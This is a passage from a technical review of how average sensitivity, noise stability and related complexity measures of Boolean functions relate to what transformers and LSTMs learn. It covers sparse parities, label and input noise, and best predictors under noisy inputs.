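Haris and colleagues also used noise stability to speed up training. They made a noisy copy of each training sequence, keeping each token with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replacing it with a random one. For each possible answer, they multiplied the probabilities the model gave it on the two versions. They then added up these products and subtracted a multiple of the sum from the loss, so the loss is lower when the model gives the same confident answer to both versions.

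With this regulariser, a model trained on addition modulo 113 generalised after about 3,300 iterations instead of about 4,500. Haris and colleagues call this a 36% acceleration and report about 35% for parities of two or three bits with noisy labels. On text from Wikipedia, the model reached 70% accuracy after 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, which they call a 75% speed-up. The 36% and 75% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the increase in speed and the second is the reduction in iterations. Measured as a reduction in iterations, the gain on modular addition is 27%.

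Each iteration also takes more compute, because the model also processes the noisy copy. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, as is usual, one extra forward pass adds a third to the total. The 3,300 iterations then take as much compute as 4,400 ordinary ones, which removes almost all of the saving on modular addition. The saving on text would remain, but that experiment used a tiny model, with four layers, vectors of 30 numbers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and only 1,000 training examples.

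Surprisingly, the regulariser helps with parities, even though they have low noise stability. Without the regulariser, a transformer starts with high noise stability, which falls towards the target's value of ρ^k during training. The fall begins before the error on new strings drops, so it can serve as an early sign of generalisation. The regulariser pushes noise stability up instead, and Haris and colleagues leave open why this helps. They also did not compare the regulariser with one based on changing single tokens, so the speed-ups do not show that noise stability is the better measure.

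### Other candidate measures

The table compares several measures on functions of 25 bits. Output entropy is −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p), where p is the share of inputs with output 1.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Changed by 10% noise | Degree | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Shortest description | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.0000015 | almost 0% | 25 | almost all | short | almost 0 |
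| Dictator | 1 | 10% | 1 | none | short | 1 |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 30% | 4 | none | short | 1 |
| Majority | 4.03 | 20% | 25 | 69% | short | 1 |
| Random function | 12.5 | 46% | 25 | almost none | about 34 million bits | 1 |
| Parity of all bits | 25 | 50% | 25 | none | short | 1 |

Degree ranks parities correctly by difficulty, but it ranks majority and OR as high as the full parity. It is also fragile, because changing a function's output on a single string changes every Fourier coefficient by 2/2^n. One error among the trillion strings of 40 bits therefore raises the degree of a dictator from 1 to 40. No practical sample would reveal such an error, so exact degree is useless for large models.

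*Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) combines degree with average sensitivity to choose target functions of varied complexity. The method requires computing both values for every Boolean function, which is already infeasible for 6-bit inputs because there are 2^64 such functions.

The sensitivity profile contains at least as much information as average sensitivity, and it distinguishes the original pair. The parity of 4 bits has sensitivity 4 at every input, while majority on 25 bits has sensitivity 13 at 31% of inputs and 0 at the rest. O'Donnell shows that multiplying f(x) by the sensitivity at x multiplies each term of the Fourier expansion by its degree. So if the profile is flat, with sensitivity k at every input, every term has degree k, and for k above 1 there are no single-bit terms to start learning from.

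Kövér and colleagues focus on the number of inputs with sensitivity 0, which is zero for both dictators and parities. We can estimate the common values in a profile by sampling, which takes n + 1 runs per string, but we can't estimate the rare ones this way. For a two-layer transformer of width 64 and strings of 100 bits, the sensitivity-0 strings in their theorem make up about one in 400 million of all strings, which is far too rare to find by sampling.

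Description length separates structured functions from random ones. Since no program can compute the shortest description in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity in their 7-bit experiments. It counts the new patterns in the output table, read from start to finish. Parity scores low because its table repeats the same blocks. As Zhao observes, a parity is easy to describe once we know its bits. Naming 4 input bits out of 40 takes 17 bits of information, while naming the 25 that a majority depends on takes 36. Description length therefore ranks the parity as simpler, although it is the harder function. Lempel-Ziv complexity can also greatly overestimate description length, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator has a short program but does not compress.

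The full truth table of a large model is too long to write out. Compressing the outputs on a random sample of inputs does not solve the problem, because neighbouring entries no longer have related inputs. On 1,000 random strings, the outputs of parity and majority both look like 1,000 coin tosses, so the compressed length essentially measures only the output entropy.

Entropy is the easiest of these measures to estimate because it needs only one run per input. It separates nearly constant functions from balanced ones, but it has the same value for every balanced function, from a dictator to a random function. Low average sensitivity already implies low entropy. For example, by the edge-isoperimetric inequality, a function with average sensitivity 0.1 takes its rarer output value on at most 0.7% of inputs.

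Noise stability does best in this comparison, but like average sensitivity, it is limited because it depends only on the total weight at each degree. For example, the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ has the same noise stability at every noise level as a sum of ten parities of the same sizes on separate bits. But only in the staircase does each term after the first add one bit to the previous one, building up to the 10-bit parity.

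### The case for keeping average sensitivity

One argument for average sensitivity is that it takes little computation to estimate, with two runs of the model per sample. This is an advantage over degree, the full profile and description length, but noise stability also takes two runs per sample and can need fewer samples when inputs are long. For majority on 10,001 bits, estimating the effect of a single flip to within 10% takes about 48,000 samples, because only 0.8% of flips change the output. Estimating the effect of 10% noise to the same accuracy takes about 1,500.

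A better argument is that average sensitivity bounds many of the other measures. It is a lower bound on the degree and the maximum sensitivity, and it gives an upper bound on noise sensitivity. Since 1 − (1 − 2δ)^k is at most 2δk, the Fourier formula implies that noise changes the output with probability at most δ · AS(f). With average sensitivity 4 and 1% noise, this bound is 4%, close to the 3.9% and 3.6% in the table for the original pair. O'Donnell shows that when each bit flips with probability 1/n, an average of one flip per input, the output changes with probability between 0.43 and 1 times the normalised sensitivity. Average sensitivity therefore measures noise sensitivity at that noise level, up to a small factor.

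Low average sensitivity guarantees stability under weak noise and limits high-degree weight, but functions with high average sensitivity can have these properties too, as majority on long strings shows. Average sensitivity also does not predict training time, since the parity of 4 out of 1,000 bits has very low average sensitivity for its length but is still hard for gradient descent to learn.

A measure can also be useful in a proof without ranking every pair of functions correctly. It only has to be provably small for every function a given kind of network can compute and large for the target function. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used Kane's bound on the average sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions to rule out parity for single-layer transformers. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same bound to study how large a network of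 sigmoid neurons must be. Such arguments are unaffected by the fact that majority on 25 bits and parity on 4 bits have almost the same average sensitivity.

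## Does the sensitivity of the target predict whether a network learns it?

Researchers have compared the sensitivity of target functions with the success of trained networks since at least 2001. In *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, Franco (2001) proposed a complexity score computed from a function's table of outputs. The first term, C₁, is the share of pairs of neighbouring strings with opposite outputs, which is the normalised sensitivity. The second term, C₂, is the same share for pairs that differ in two bits. Further terms cover larger distances, but Franco used only the first two.

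### All functions of four bits

Franco trained a network with seven hidden neurons on each of the 65,536 functions of 4 bits, using eight of the 16 strings for training and four to decide when to stop. The table shows the accuracy on the remaining four. The last column gives the number of passes through the training data needed to reduce the training error to 0.25.

| Normalised sensitivity | Functions | Accuracy on unseen strings | Training time |
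|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 0.83 | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 0.65 | 67 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 0.55 | 88 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 0.46 | 114 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 0.41 | 137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 0.40 | 158 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 0.35 | 195 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 208 |

Training time rises with sensitivity throughout. Accuracy falls until the last row, which contains only parity and its negation.

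The average accuracy over all functions was 0.50, and Franco proved that every learner has this average. For any unseen string, each function has a partner that differs from it only on that string. Both functions produce the same training labels, so the learner gives the same answer on the unseen string, which is right for one function and wrong for the other. Accuracy on that string therefore averages 0.5 over each pair, and so over all functions. The theorem does not imply that the functions on which a network falls below chance are the sensitive ones.

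### Most of the early link comes from unbalanced outputs

A function that almost always outputs 0 has low sensitivity, and a network can score well on it by always answering 0. For the 96 functions with sensitivities between 0.1 and 0.2, always giving the function's more common output would be right 90% of the time on average, and Franco's networks scored 88%. For the next 424 functions, both figures were 83%.

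The same strategy of always giving the more common training label scores below chance on balanced functions. If five of the eight training strings of a balanced 4-bit function are labelled 1, only three of the other eight are. The strategy would be right on about 40% of unseen strings, which is close to the results for sensitivities between 0.6 and 0.8. Only the 0.35 in the next row is clearly lower.

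Franco compared two families of random functions on 8 bits and found that functions with the same C₁ had different accuracies. When C₂ was added to the score, functions with the same score had similar accuracies across the two families. Franco took this as a sign that C₂ makes the score more accurate. *The influence of oppositely classified examples on the generalization complexity* (Franco and Anthony, 2006) describes C₂ as a measure of randomness or lack of structure.

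Imbalance explains this result too. The first family includes fully random functions, with C₁ = C₂ = 0.5. The second family starts from parity and changes some of its 1s to 0s. Changing half of the 1s gives C₁ = 0.5 and C₂ = 0.25, and makes 75% of the outputs 0. If a fraction p of a function's outputs are 1, the expected value of C₁ + C₂ is 4p(1−p) in both families. This is the function's variance, so in this comparison the two-term score measures only how balanced the outputs are.

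A larger experiment from 2006 has the same problem. In *Neural Network Architecture Selection*, Gómez, Franco and colleagues trained networks of 5 to 100 hidden neurons on 1,000 functions of 8 bits. They made the functions by randomly changing outputs of a constant function, so the expected score is again 4p(1−p). We can solve this for p and calculate how often the more common output occurs.

| C₁ + C₂ | Measured accuracy | Always giving the more common output |
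|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| 0.27 | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
| 0.64 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| 0.86 | 0.695 | 0.687 |
| 0.97 | 0.585 | 0.587 |

The two accuracies differ by less than 0.01 at all ten levels that Gómez and colleagues tested. No learner could have done better on average, because the labels of different strings are independent. They also report that more complex functions need larger networks, but these functions have no structure for a larger network to learn.

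The two-term score ranks some structured functions differently from average sensitivity. Flipping two bits changes a parity only if the parity includes exactly one of them. Full parity therefore has C₂ = 0 and a total score of 1, the same as a random function. On 4 bits, the highest score is 1.25, for the parity of three bits. Franco trained networks on 8-bit functions with scores of around 1.1, and accuracy stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 for every hidden layer size from 1 to 45. Always predicting the more common training label would give an accuracy of about 0.475 on a balanced 8-bit function, so accuracy below 0.5 does not show that the networks generalised in the wrong direction.

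Symmetric functions, whose output depends only on the number of 1s, provide a better test because they have structure that a network could learn. Franco trained networks on all 512 such functions of 8 bits. On average, accuracy fell as C₁ rose, but it varied among functions with the same C₁, and functions with a score around 0.6 did unexpectedly well. Gómez, Cannas and colleagues (2014) later extended the score to continuous data in *The Generalization Complexity Measure for Continuous Input Data* and called the first of its two terms the more influential.

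### Random transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided imbalance by using parities, which are balanced at every size. They compared transformers with LSTMs, which read a string one bit at a time and update an internal memory after each one.

The first experiments measured the sensitivity of untrained networks, mostly on 20-bit strings, with weights drawn in four ways. Two of these, a uniform distribution between −10 and 10 and a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, produce large weights. The other two are versions of the Xavier scheme, which is common in practice and uses smaller weights in wider networks. With large weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs had higher sensitivity, though still below the 0.5 of a random function. With Xavier weights, both types had low sensitivity, and transformers were somewhat less sensitive than LSTMs.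 The large gap therefore appeared only with weights that people rarely use to start training.

With weights sampled uniformly, adding layers made transformers more sensitive, but even 12-layer transformers were much less sensitive than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers became less sensitive as they grew wider or the strings grew longer, while LSTMs stayed highly sensitive on strings of up to 200 bits. The random transformers' attention was close to hard attention, where each head looks at a single position. Shallow circuits of AND and OR gates can simulate hard-attention transformers, and such circuits have low average sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the bias towards low sensitivity.

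They also tested how often random networks compute parity on 5-bit strings. About one in 30,000 LSTMs did, while a function chosen uniformly at random has a less than one in two billion chance of being parity. None of 10 million transformers computed it.

### Sensitivity during training

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings, each randomly labelled 0 or 1. They repeated this for 20 datasets, with 100 runs of each type of network. Sensitivity rose during training in both types, but once the networks had fitted all their labels, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

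The labels are random, so this experiment cannot test generalisation, but it shows that the two types of network label unseen strings differently. Memorising 1,000 isolated strings barely raises average sensitivity, so the LSTMs' higher value must come from how they label strings far from the training data.

### Parity, sparse parity and the reversal

The main experiment used two targets on 40-bit strings, the parity of all the bits and the parity of 4 of them. Each training set had 30,000 strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues extensively tuned the size and learning rate of both types of network.

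On full parity, LSTMs generalised well across many settings, while transformers had trouble fitting even the training data. But on the 4-bit parity, transformers generalised, while LSTMs fitted every training label but did hardly better than chance on new strings. Dropout and weight penalties, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, only delayed this overfitting or stopped the LSTMs from fitting the training data at all.

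A further experiment combined both targets in one dataset of 15,000 strings of 30 bits. The first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs reached 100% training accuracy, but on new strings they were almost always right on full parity and right only half the time on the 4-bit parity. Transformers reached about 75% training accuracy, and the reverse was true of their results on new strings. Both types of network saw the same data, so the choice of training examples cannot explain the difference.

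The reversal depends on string length, since both types learned both kinds of parity on strings of up to 20 bits. It may also depend on the optimiser, since neither type learned either parity with plain SGD. All the successes used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

### Noisy labels and other sparse functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues then flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels for the 4-bit parity. The transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, which means they had learned the parity and predicted it even where the label was false. In some cases they began to fit the false labels with long enough training. The LSTMs fitted both the correct and the false labels but remained at chance on new strings.

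The table adds the other sparse targets. The noise is 10% for the random functions and between 10% and 30% for majorities and dictators.

| Target | Average sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 40 bits, no noise | 40 | fail | learn it |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits, with or without noise | 4 | learn it | chance level |
| Ten random functions of 5 of 50 bits, noisy | 2.5 on average | learn all ten | struggle to exceed 75% |
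| Majority of 5 of 50–200 bits, noisy | 1.9 | near perfect | below 75% on long strings |
| Dictator on 100–700 bits, noisy | 1 | near perfect | below 75% on long strings |

LSTMs did better without label noise, learning some of the random 5-bit functions on strings shorter than 150 bits. But although LSTMs learned a function of sensitivity 40 from clean labels, they could fail to learn a dictator function when some labels were false. When LSTMs overfitted sparse targets, their final sensitivity was much higher than the target's. The transformers' sensitivity rose during training and stopped at the target's value.

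### Where the transformers' success stops

With 2,500 training strings, transformers found the 4-bit parity in under 10,000 steps. With 1,000 strings, every run overfitted, although 21 examples are usually enough in principle to identify the parity. With 5,000 to 10,000 strings, the deeper transformers sometimes overfitted. A two-layer transformer generalised within 20,000 steps in more than 75 of 100 runs.

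Transformers also stop succeeding as the number of bits grows. With 10% noise, they learned every function of 3 out of 50 bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to generalise well with 5 relevant bits out of 100, a setting in which the transformers of Kövér and colleagues also struggled with parity.

Average sensitivity hardly distinguishes the parity of 5 bits out of 100 from the parity of 4 bits out of 40, and normalised sensitivity ranks them in the wrong order, at 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The number of candidate sets is a better guide to difficulty. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 bits out of 100, over 800 times as many as for 4 out of 40.

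### Evidence against the low-sensitivity explanation

The bias towards low sensitivity led Bhattamishra and colleagues to try sparse functions, but they say it does not directly explain why transformers learn them. For sparse parities, they expect the mechanism to resemble the one that Barak and colleagues describe, in which the gradient gradually singles out the relevant bits. They say that the details are unclear and that they do not know why LSTMs overfit.

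Two of their results went against the hypothesis. The first came from strings of variable length. They inserted a third symbol at random places, which did not affect the label, so a network had to count only the 0s and 1s to find the relevant bits. The targets were parities and majorities of 5 bits, so in an informal sense their sensitivity was still low. But transformers lost most of their advantage over LSTMs, and did better only when the lengths varied very little. Both types of network learned the parities only on strings shorter than about 40 symbols, and the majorities only on strings shorter than about 100.

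The second came from film reviews labelled positive or negative, in the SST and IMDB datasets. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced one word at a time with random words and recorded how often the predicted label changed. This version of sensitivity rose during training for both transformers and LSTMs, as sensitivity had on bit strings, but the transformers did not end with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

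On SST, more sensitive networks had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, had lower sensitivity and higher test accuracy than networks trained from scratch. The link between sensitivity and generalisation disappeared when Bhattamishra and colleagues added noise to the words' vectors instead of replacing the words, so it depends on how one perturbs a sentence.

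### The match between target and architecture

LSTMs learn full parity and fail on the 4-bit parity, while transformers do the opposite. Neither sensitivity nor any other complexity measure that gives each function one number can predict the results for both architectures, because it ranks the two parities the same way for both.

One plausible reason for the difference is the number of memory states needed by a model that reads one bit at a time. Full parity needs only two states, one for an even and one for an odd number of 1s so far, and the same rule applies at every step. For the parity of 4 bits out of 40, the model must also track its position, because only some bits count. This can take up to about 80 states, two for each position. A transformer can attend directly to four positions, but it cannot give all 40 a large attention weight at once.

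However, position cannot be the whole explanation. Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave LSTMs a learned code for each position, and these networks still overfitted on the 4-bit parity.

The prior over functions depends on the architecture. Parity is fairly common among small random LSTMs and absent from the sample of random transformers, which fits what the two types learn on 40 bits. But the sample covers only 5-bit strings, and transformers can learn parity on strings of up to 20 bits. A function can therefore be very rare in the prior and still be learnable.

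Sensitivity is more useful for comparing targets within one architecture. For transformers on 40 bits, the full parity is much harder to learn than the 4-bit parity, as expected from its higher sensitivity. But sensitivity can mislead even within one architecture, as the parity of 5 out of 100 bits shows. Targets with equal sensitivity can also differ in difficulty, as in the previous section's comparison of a 4-bit parity with majority on 25 bits.

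### Tests from 2026

Peters and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison and found that transformers again did better than LSTMs on sparse parities and majorities when the noise was in the inputs, though not on Boolean functions in general.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers and pretrained language models on a range of tasks. Only one of the theories, Hahn and Rofin's account of average sensitivity, concerns what a transformer can learn, while the other six concern what it can compute.

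None of the seven theories explained all the successes and failures. Their predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than their predictions that it is easy. This fits the evidence on sensitivity. Transformers fail on long full parities, as predicted, but they also fail on some low-sensitivity targets.

Altabaa and colleagues add that a theory can correctly predict a failure but give the wrong reason for it. Their transformers could not fit even the training data for parity. They take this as a sign of an obstacle in optimisation, whereas several of the theories predict failure on the grounds that transformers cannot compute parity at all. They also found that the way a transformer encodes positions strongly affects whether it generalises to longer strings, and that different tasks need different encodings. The encoding is part of the network, so no measure of the target alone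 can account for its effect.

In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman trained 10,000 randomly connected five-neuron recurrent networks on two sets of 2,000 functions of 5 bits. They drew one set uniformly at random. For the other, they grouped all the functions by degree and total influence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. The networks performed very similarly on both sets.

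That similarity is weak evidence about whether average sensitivity predicts success. Sampling every group in proportion to its size largely reproduces a uniform sample. On 5 bits, the average sensitivity of a random function has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so both sets contain few functions with very low or very high values. Testing the prediction would require similar numbers of functions at each level of sensitivity, with results reported separately for each level.

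The study also trained every network on the full table of outputs, so it measured which functions a network can fit, not how well it generalises. Talpir and Schneidman trained all 4,096 possible four-neuron networks on all 65,536 functions of 4 bits. Some networks learned almost none of the functions and others learned nearly all. Three features of the wiring predicted most of this variation: the number of connections, the number of pairs of neurons connected in both directions, and the number of loops of three neurons.

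Sensitivity has been most precise as a predictor in the frozen-bit experiments of Abbe and colleagues. There it predicts how much error missing data causes in a network that has fitted the rest of the data, not whether a network will learn the target from random examples.

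## When does a preference for low sensitivity do harm?

A preference for low sensitivity may protect a network from errors in the input bits, because a low-sensitivity function rarely changes its output when a few bits are wrong. But noise in the training inputs may already make the target look simpler than it is, and the preference then pulls the network further from the truth. Teney (2025) writes in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* that simplicity is a good prior on average but not necessarily the best choice for every task.

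### Protection against noise at test time

Suppose a network has learned a function g from clean data, and at test time noise flips each input bit independently with probability p. As we saw from the Fourier formula, the noise changes the output with probability at most p · AS(g). We can also get this bound by applying the noise one bit at a time. The step for bit i changes the output with probability p · Infᵢ(g), and these probabilities sum to p · AS(g). If g disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of clean strings, its error on noisy strings is at most ε + p · AS(g).

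For the parity of 4 bits and p = 0.05, the bound on the effect of noise is 0.20, and the exact value is (1 − 0.9⁴)/2 = 0.172. The bound is higher because it ignores flips that cancel, whereas the output changes only when an odd number of bits flip. For the parity of 40 bits, the exact value is 0.493, but the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Low sensitivity protects a network only if ε is also small. A constant function has average sensitivity 0, but on a balanced target it is wrong half the time at every noise level.

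Peters and colleagues use the bound to explain why transformers trained on clean data cope with noisy inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues also connect this robustness with low sensitivity. The experiments by Peters and colleagues test the reverse case, in which networks train on noisy inputs and must then give correct answers on clean ones.

### The best predictor for noisy inputs

To make a training example, Peters and colleagues draw a random string x, compute its label f(x), and then flip each bit of x with probability p to get a noisy string z. The network receives only z and the label f(x), which may be wrong for z.

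The best prediction for z is the label its original string was more likely to have. All strings are equally likely and the noise is symmetric, so the original string is distributed like a noisy copy of z. With outputs coded as −1 and +1, the best prediction is therefore the sign of the average of f over noisy copies of z. Averaging multiplies each Fourier coefficient f̂(S) by (1−2p)^|S|. At p = 0.2, single-bit coefficients keep 60% of their size, 4-bit coefficients keep 13%, and 8-bit coefficients keep less than 2%.

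Noise in the input can change which function predicts best, as the AND of four bits shows. Suppose each bit is flipped with probability p = 0.2. Even when all four noisy bits are 1, the probability that the original bits were all 1 is only 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so the best predictor always answers 0. It is wrong on 6.3% of noisy strings, while AND is wrong on 7.4%. The best predictor has an average sensitivity of 0, compared with 0.5 for AND.

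Peters and colleagues also calculate the effect for a uniformly random function of many bits. The smoothed values at two neighbouring strings are approximately Gaussian, with correlation r = 2p(1−p)/(p² + (1−p)²). By the same wedge argument as for random networks, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π, so the best predictor's average sensitivity is about n · arccos(r)/π. This is 0.43n at 10% noise, 0.30n at 25% and 0.13n at 40%, compared with 0.5n for the target.

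Smoothing always reduces high-degree terms, but taking the sign can bring them back, so the best predictor is not always less sensitive than the target. Peters and colleagues found no exceptions among functions of up to 4 bits, or among several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits. They did find one among linear threshold functions of 6 bits:

f(x) = sign(0.3 + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.3x₄ + 0.4x₅ + 0.9x₆).

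This target function outputs +1 whenever x₆ is +1, and on 5 of the 32 strings where x₆ is −1. At 40% noise, the best predictor outputs +1 on 14 of those 32 strings. Counting the edges of the cube gives an average sensitivity of 1.3125 for the target and 1.375 for the best predictor.

Correlated noise could produce larger exceptions. If two bits always flip together, noise preserves their parity but shrinks the coefficients of the individual bits, so high-degree terms can become relatively more important.

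### Functions that are their own best predictor

*Self-Predicting Boolean Functions* (Weinberger and Shayevitz, 2018) studies functions that coincide with their best predictor. Every parity does so at every noise level below 50%, because smoothing multiplies its only coefficient by a positive number.

Majority on an odd number of bits also keeps its sign on every string when smoothed by noise. The noise treats all bits alike, so the smoothed majority depends only on the number of ones. It moves in one direction as that number rises, and flipping every bit reverses its sign, so it changes sign at the halfway point, as majority does.

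Any function of k bits is its own best predictor if (1−p)^k, the probability that noise flips none of those bits, is at least 1/2. This holds for noise of up to 13% for 5 bits, 11% for 6 and 9% for 7. For functions that depend on all n bits of a long string, it holds up to an average of about 0.69 flips per string. Weinberger and Shayevitz prove that once the average is any fixed amount above 1, almost no function is its own best predictor. A single flip is then more likely than none, so a string whose neighbours nearly all have the opposite label probably came from one of them.

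However, using the target itself to predict from noisy inputs gives at most twice the best possible error, for any function and any noise level.

### Success on sparse parities and odd majorities

Peters and colleagues first tested targets that are their own best predictors. These were majorities of 5 out of 20 bits, 5 out of 40 and 3 out of 50, with 2,000 noisy training examples each. For each target and noise level, they trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs with varied settings. Both types of network learned the majorities reliably without noise. With modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM and came close to the theoretical limit.

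Many runs of both transformers and LSTMs failed to learn the parity of 4 out of 20 bits from 5,000 examples. The two succeeded about equally often on clean inputs, but with noise almost all the successful runs were transformers.

For a parity, noise in the inputs is equivalent to noise in the labels. The label disagrees with the parity of the noisy string exactly when the noise has flipped an odd number of relevant bits, and the probability of this is the same for every noisy string. With 4 relevant bits, each flipped with probability p = 0.05, 17.2% of the labels are in effect wrong, and transformers had already learned sparse parities at that level of label noise. The parity result therefore adds little evidence about input noise in general.

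### Failure on random juntas

The next targets were 3,200 random functions of 5 to 7 bits, embedded in 10-bit strings. Noise ranged from 0 to 30%, with 5,000 training examples. Below about 10% noise, nearly every target was its own best predictor, as Weinberger and Shayevitz's formula suggests. At higher noise, transformers reached almost the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings, with little overfitting. But their accuracy on clean strings fell, and it fell further the more sensitive the target was compared with the best predictor.

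This correlation does not show that a preference for low sensitivity caused the failures. The gap in noisy error between the target and the best predictor grew with the gap in their sensitivity. Even a network with no such preference would learn that predictor instead of the target if it minimised its error on the training distribution. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The preference also had little opportunity to affect the results on such short strings, because 5,000 random examples cover over 99% of the 1,024 possible strings.

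### The trap

To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues searched functions of 4 to 8 bits that depend only on the number of ones. They wanted a target that is more sensitive than the best predictor on noisy inputs but almost as accurate. They chose 20% noise and the target that outputs 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of 8 bits are 1. The best predictor for this target, the trap, outputs 1 when 2, 3 or 4 bits are 1.

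The exact noisy errors are 38.0% for the target and 37.6% for the trap, so the trap is expected to get only about 39 more labels right in 10,000 training examples. On clean inputs, however, the trap is wrong on 28 of the 256 settings of the relevant bits, or 11%.

Transformers trained on this data moved towards the trap, although a few runs came closer to the target. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but this was because they memorised the noisy training examples.

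The experiment supports the explanation but does not completely isolate the preference. The trap still fits the noisy data slightly better, so both the data and the preference favour it. The difference in sensitivity is also modest, at 2.625 for the trap and 3.5 for the target, although Peters and colleagues describe the trap as far less sensitive.

### The added loss term

Peters and colleagues then helped transformers escape the trap by adding the term −λ · AS(g) to the loss, where g is the network's current function and λ is a positive constant. Training minimises the loss, so this term rewards high sensitivity. The main text also describes it this way where it introduces the experiment, and only this reading fits the explanation. The abstract instead describes the term as "penalizing high-sensitivity solutions", which would make the trap more attractive.

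With the added term, transformers learned the target, but only for a narrow range of λ. The term still rewards sensitivity above the target's value of 3.5, so the parity of all 8 bits would receive a larger reward than the target. Choosing λ therefore requires some clean data or prior knowledge of the target.

The regulariser in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* pushes the model towards stable functions and speeds up training. But the labelled inputs in the paper's experiments were clean, so the data did not favour a simpler function over the target.

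The added term did not help when the target was the majority of 4 out of 30 bits, with ties counted as 1. At 32% noise, the best predictor for this target is the OR of the four bits, even though OR is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs. Its noisy error is 29.8%, compared with 32.0% for the target, a much larger gap than in the trap experiment. Transformers failed to learn the target for many values of λ and lost almost all of their advantage over LSTMs.

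Such targets can still be learned from noisy inputs in principle. Arpe (2005), in *Learning Juntas in the Presence of Noise*, gives an algorithm that uses estimates of Fourier coefficients to learn large classes of juntas efficiently, despite noise in both the inputs and the labels. If we know the noise rate p, we can average the label times the parity of a set S of noisy bits, then divide by (1−2p)^|S| to recover the original coefficient. At 20% noise, the correction factor is 7.7 for a 4-bit coefficient and 60 for an 8-bit one. The correction multiplies random errors by the same factor, so estimating the 8-bit coefficient takes about 3,500 times as many examples as it would without noise. But a network can minimise its prediction error on noisy data without making this correction.

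### Transformers and simpler networks on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. Each input contained one or more features. Each feature was the parity of a random half of a block of d bits, so its average sensitivity is d/2. In a chosen share of examples, Paren made a feature misleading by flipping one of its relevant bits.

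On a single feature, noise reduced the transformers' accuracy less than the MLPs', but a larger block size reduced it more. The MLPs often memorised noisy examples, while the transformers tended to learn the parity. More training data widened the difference.

Without noise, both the MLPs and the transformers reliably learned blocks of 16 bits from 8,000 examples in 10,000 training steps. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the MLPs learned blocks of 22 bits, but the transformers reached only 74% accuracy on 16 bits and were at chance on 18. The transformers failed partly because they trained slowly. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, they learned blocks of 18 bits from 80,000 examples and 20 bits from 240,000.

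Another experiment gave the networks five simple features, each correct 60% of the time, and a sixth that was always correct. A majority vote of the simple features is right 68% of the time, so a network needs the sixth to do better. When the sixth feature was complex and every training example was new, the transformers often failed to learn it, while the MLPs did better than they had with a fixed set of 8,000 examples. The more sensitive function fits the data better here, so the transformers' failure must be due to a preference for simple functions, slow training or both.

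Paren's results agree with those of Peters and colleagues that transformers can learn parities from noisy data. They do not test the failures on random juntas, because the best predictor of a parity is the parity itself. The noise also differs. Flipping one relevant bit always makes a parity's label wrong, so a feature that is correct 80% of the time gives 20% wrong labels at any block size. If bits flipped independently, a 3% flip rate would make about 20% of the labels wrong for a parity of 8 bits, and more for larger parities.

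The comparison of architectures is also uneven. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and they used dropout and a weight penalty. The MLPs used neither, which could account for some of their overfitting.

### Whether the noisy data favour a simpler function

When training inputs are noisy, the effect of a preference for low sensitivity depends on how sensitive the target is compared with the best noisy predictor. The table gives calculated values for the relevant bits of several targets.

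| Target | Noise | Sensitivity of target | Sensitivity of best noisy predictor | Best noisy predictor's error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 bits | any below 50% | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Majority of 5 bits | any below 50% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0% |
| AND of 4 bits | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 6% |
| At least 2 of 4 bits | 32% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Exactly 3 or 4 of 8 bits | 20% | 3.5 | 2.625 | 11% |
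| 6-bit threshold function | 40% | 1.3125 | 1.375 | 14% |

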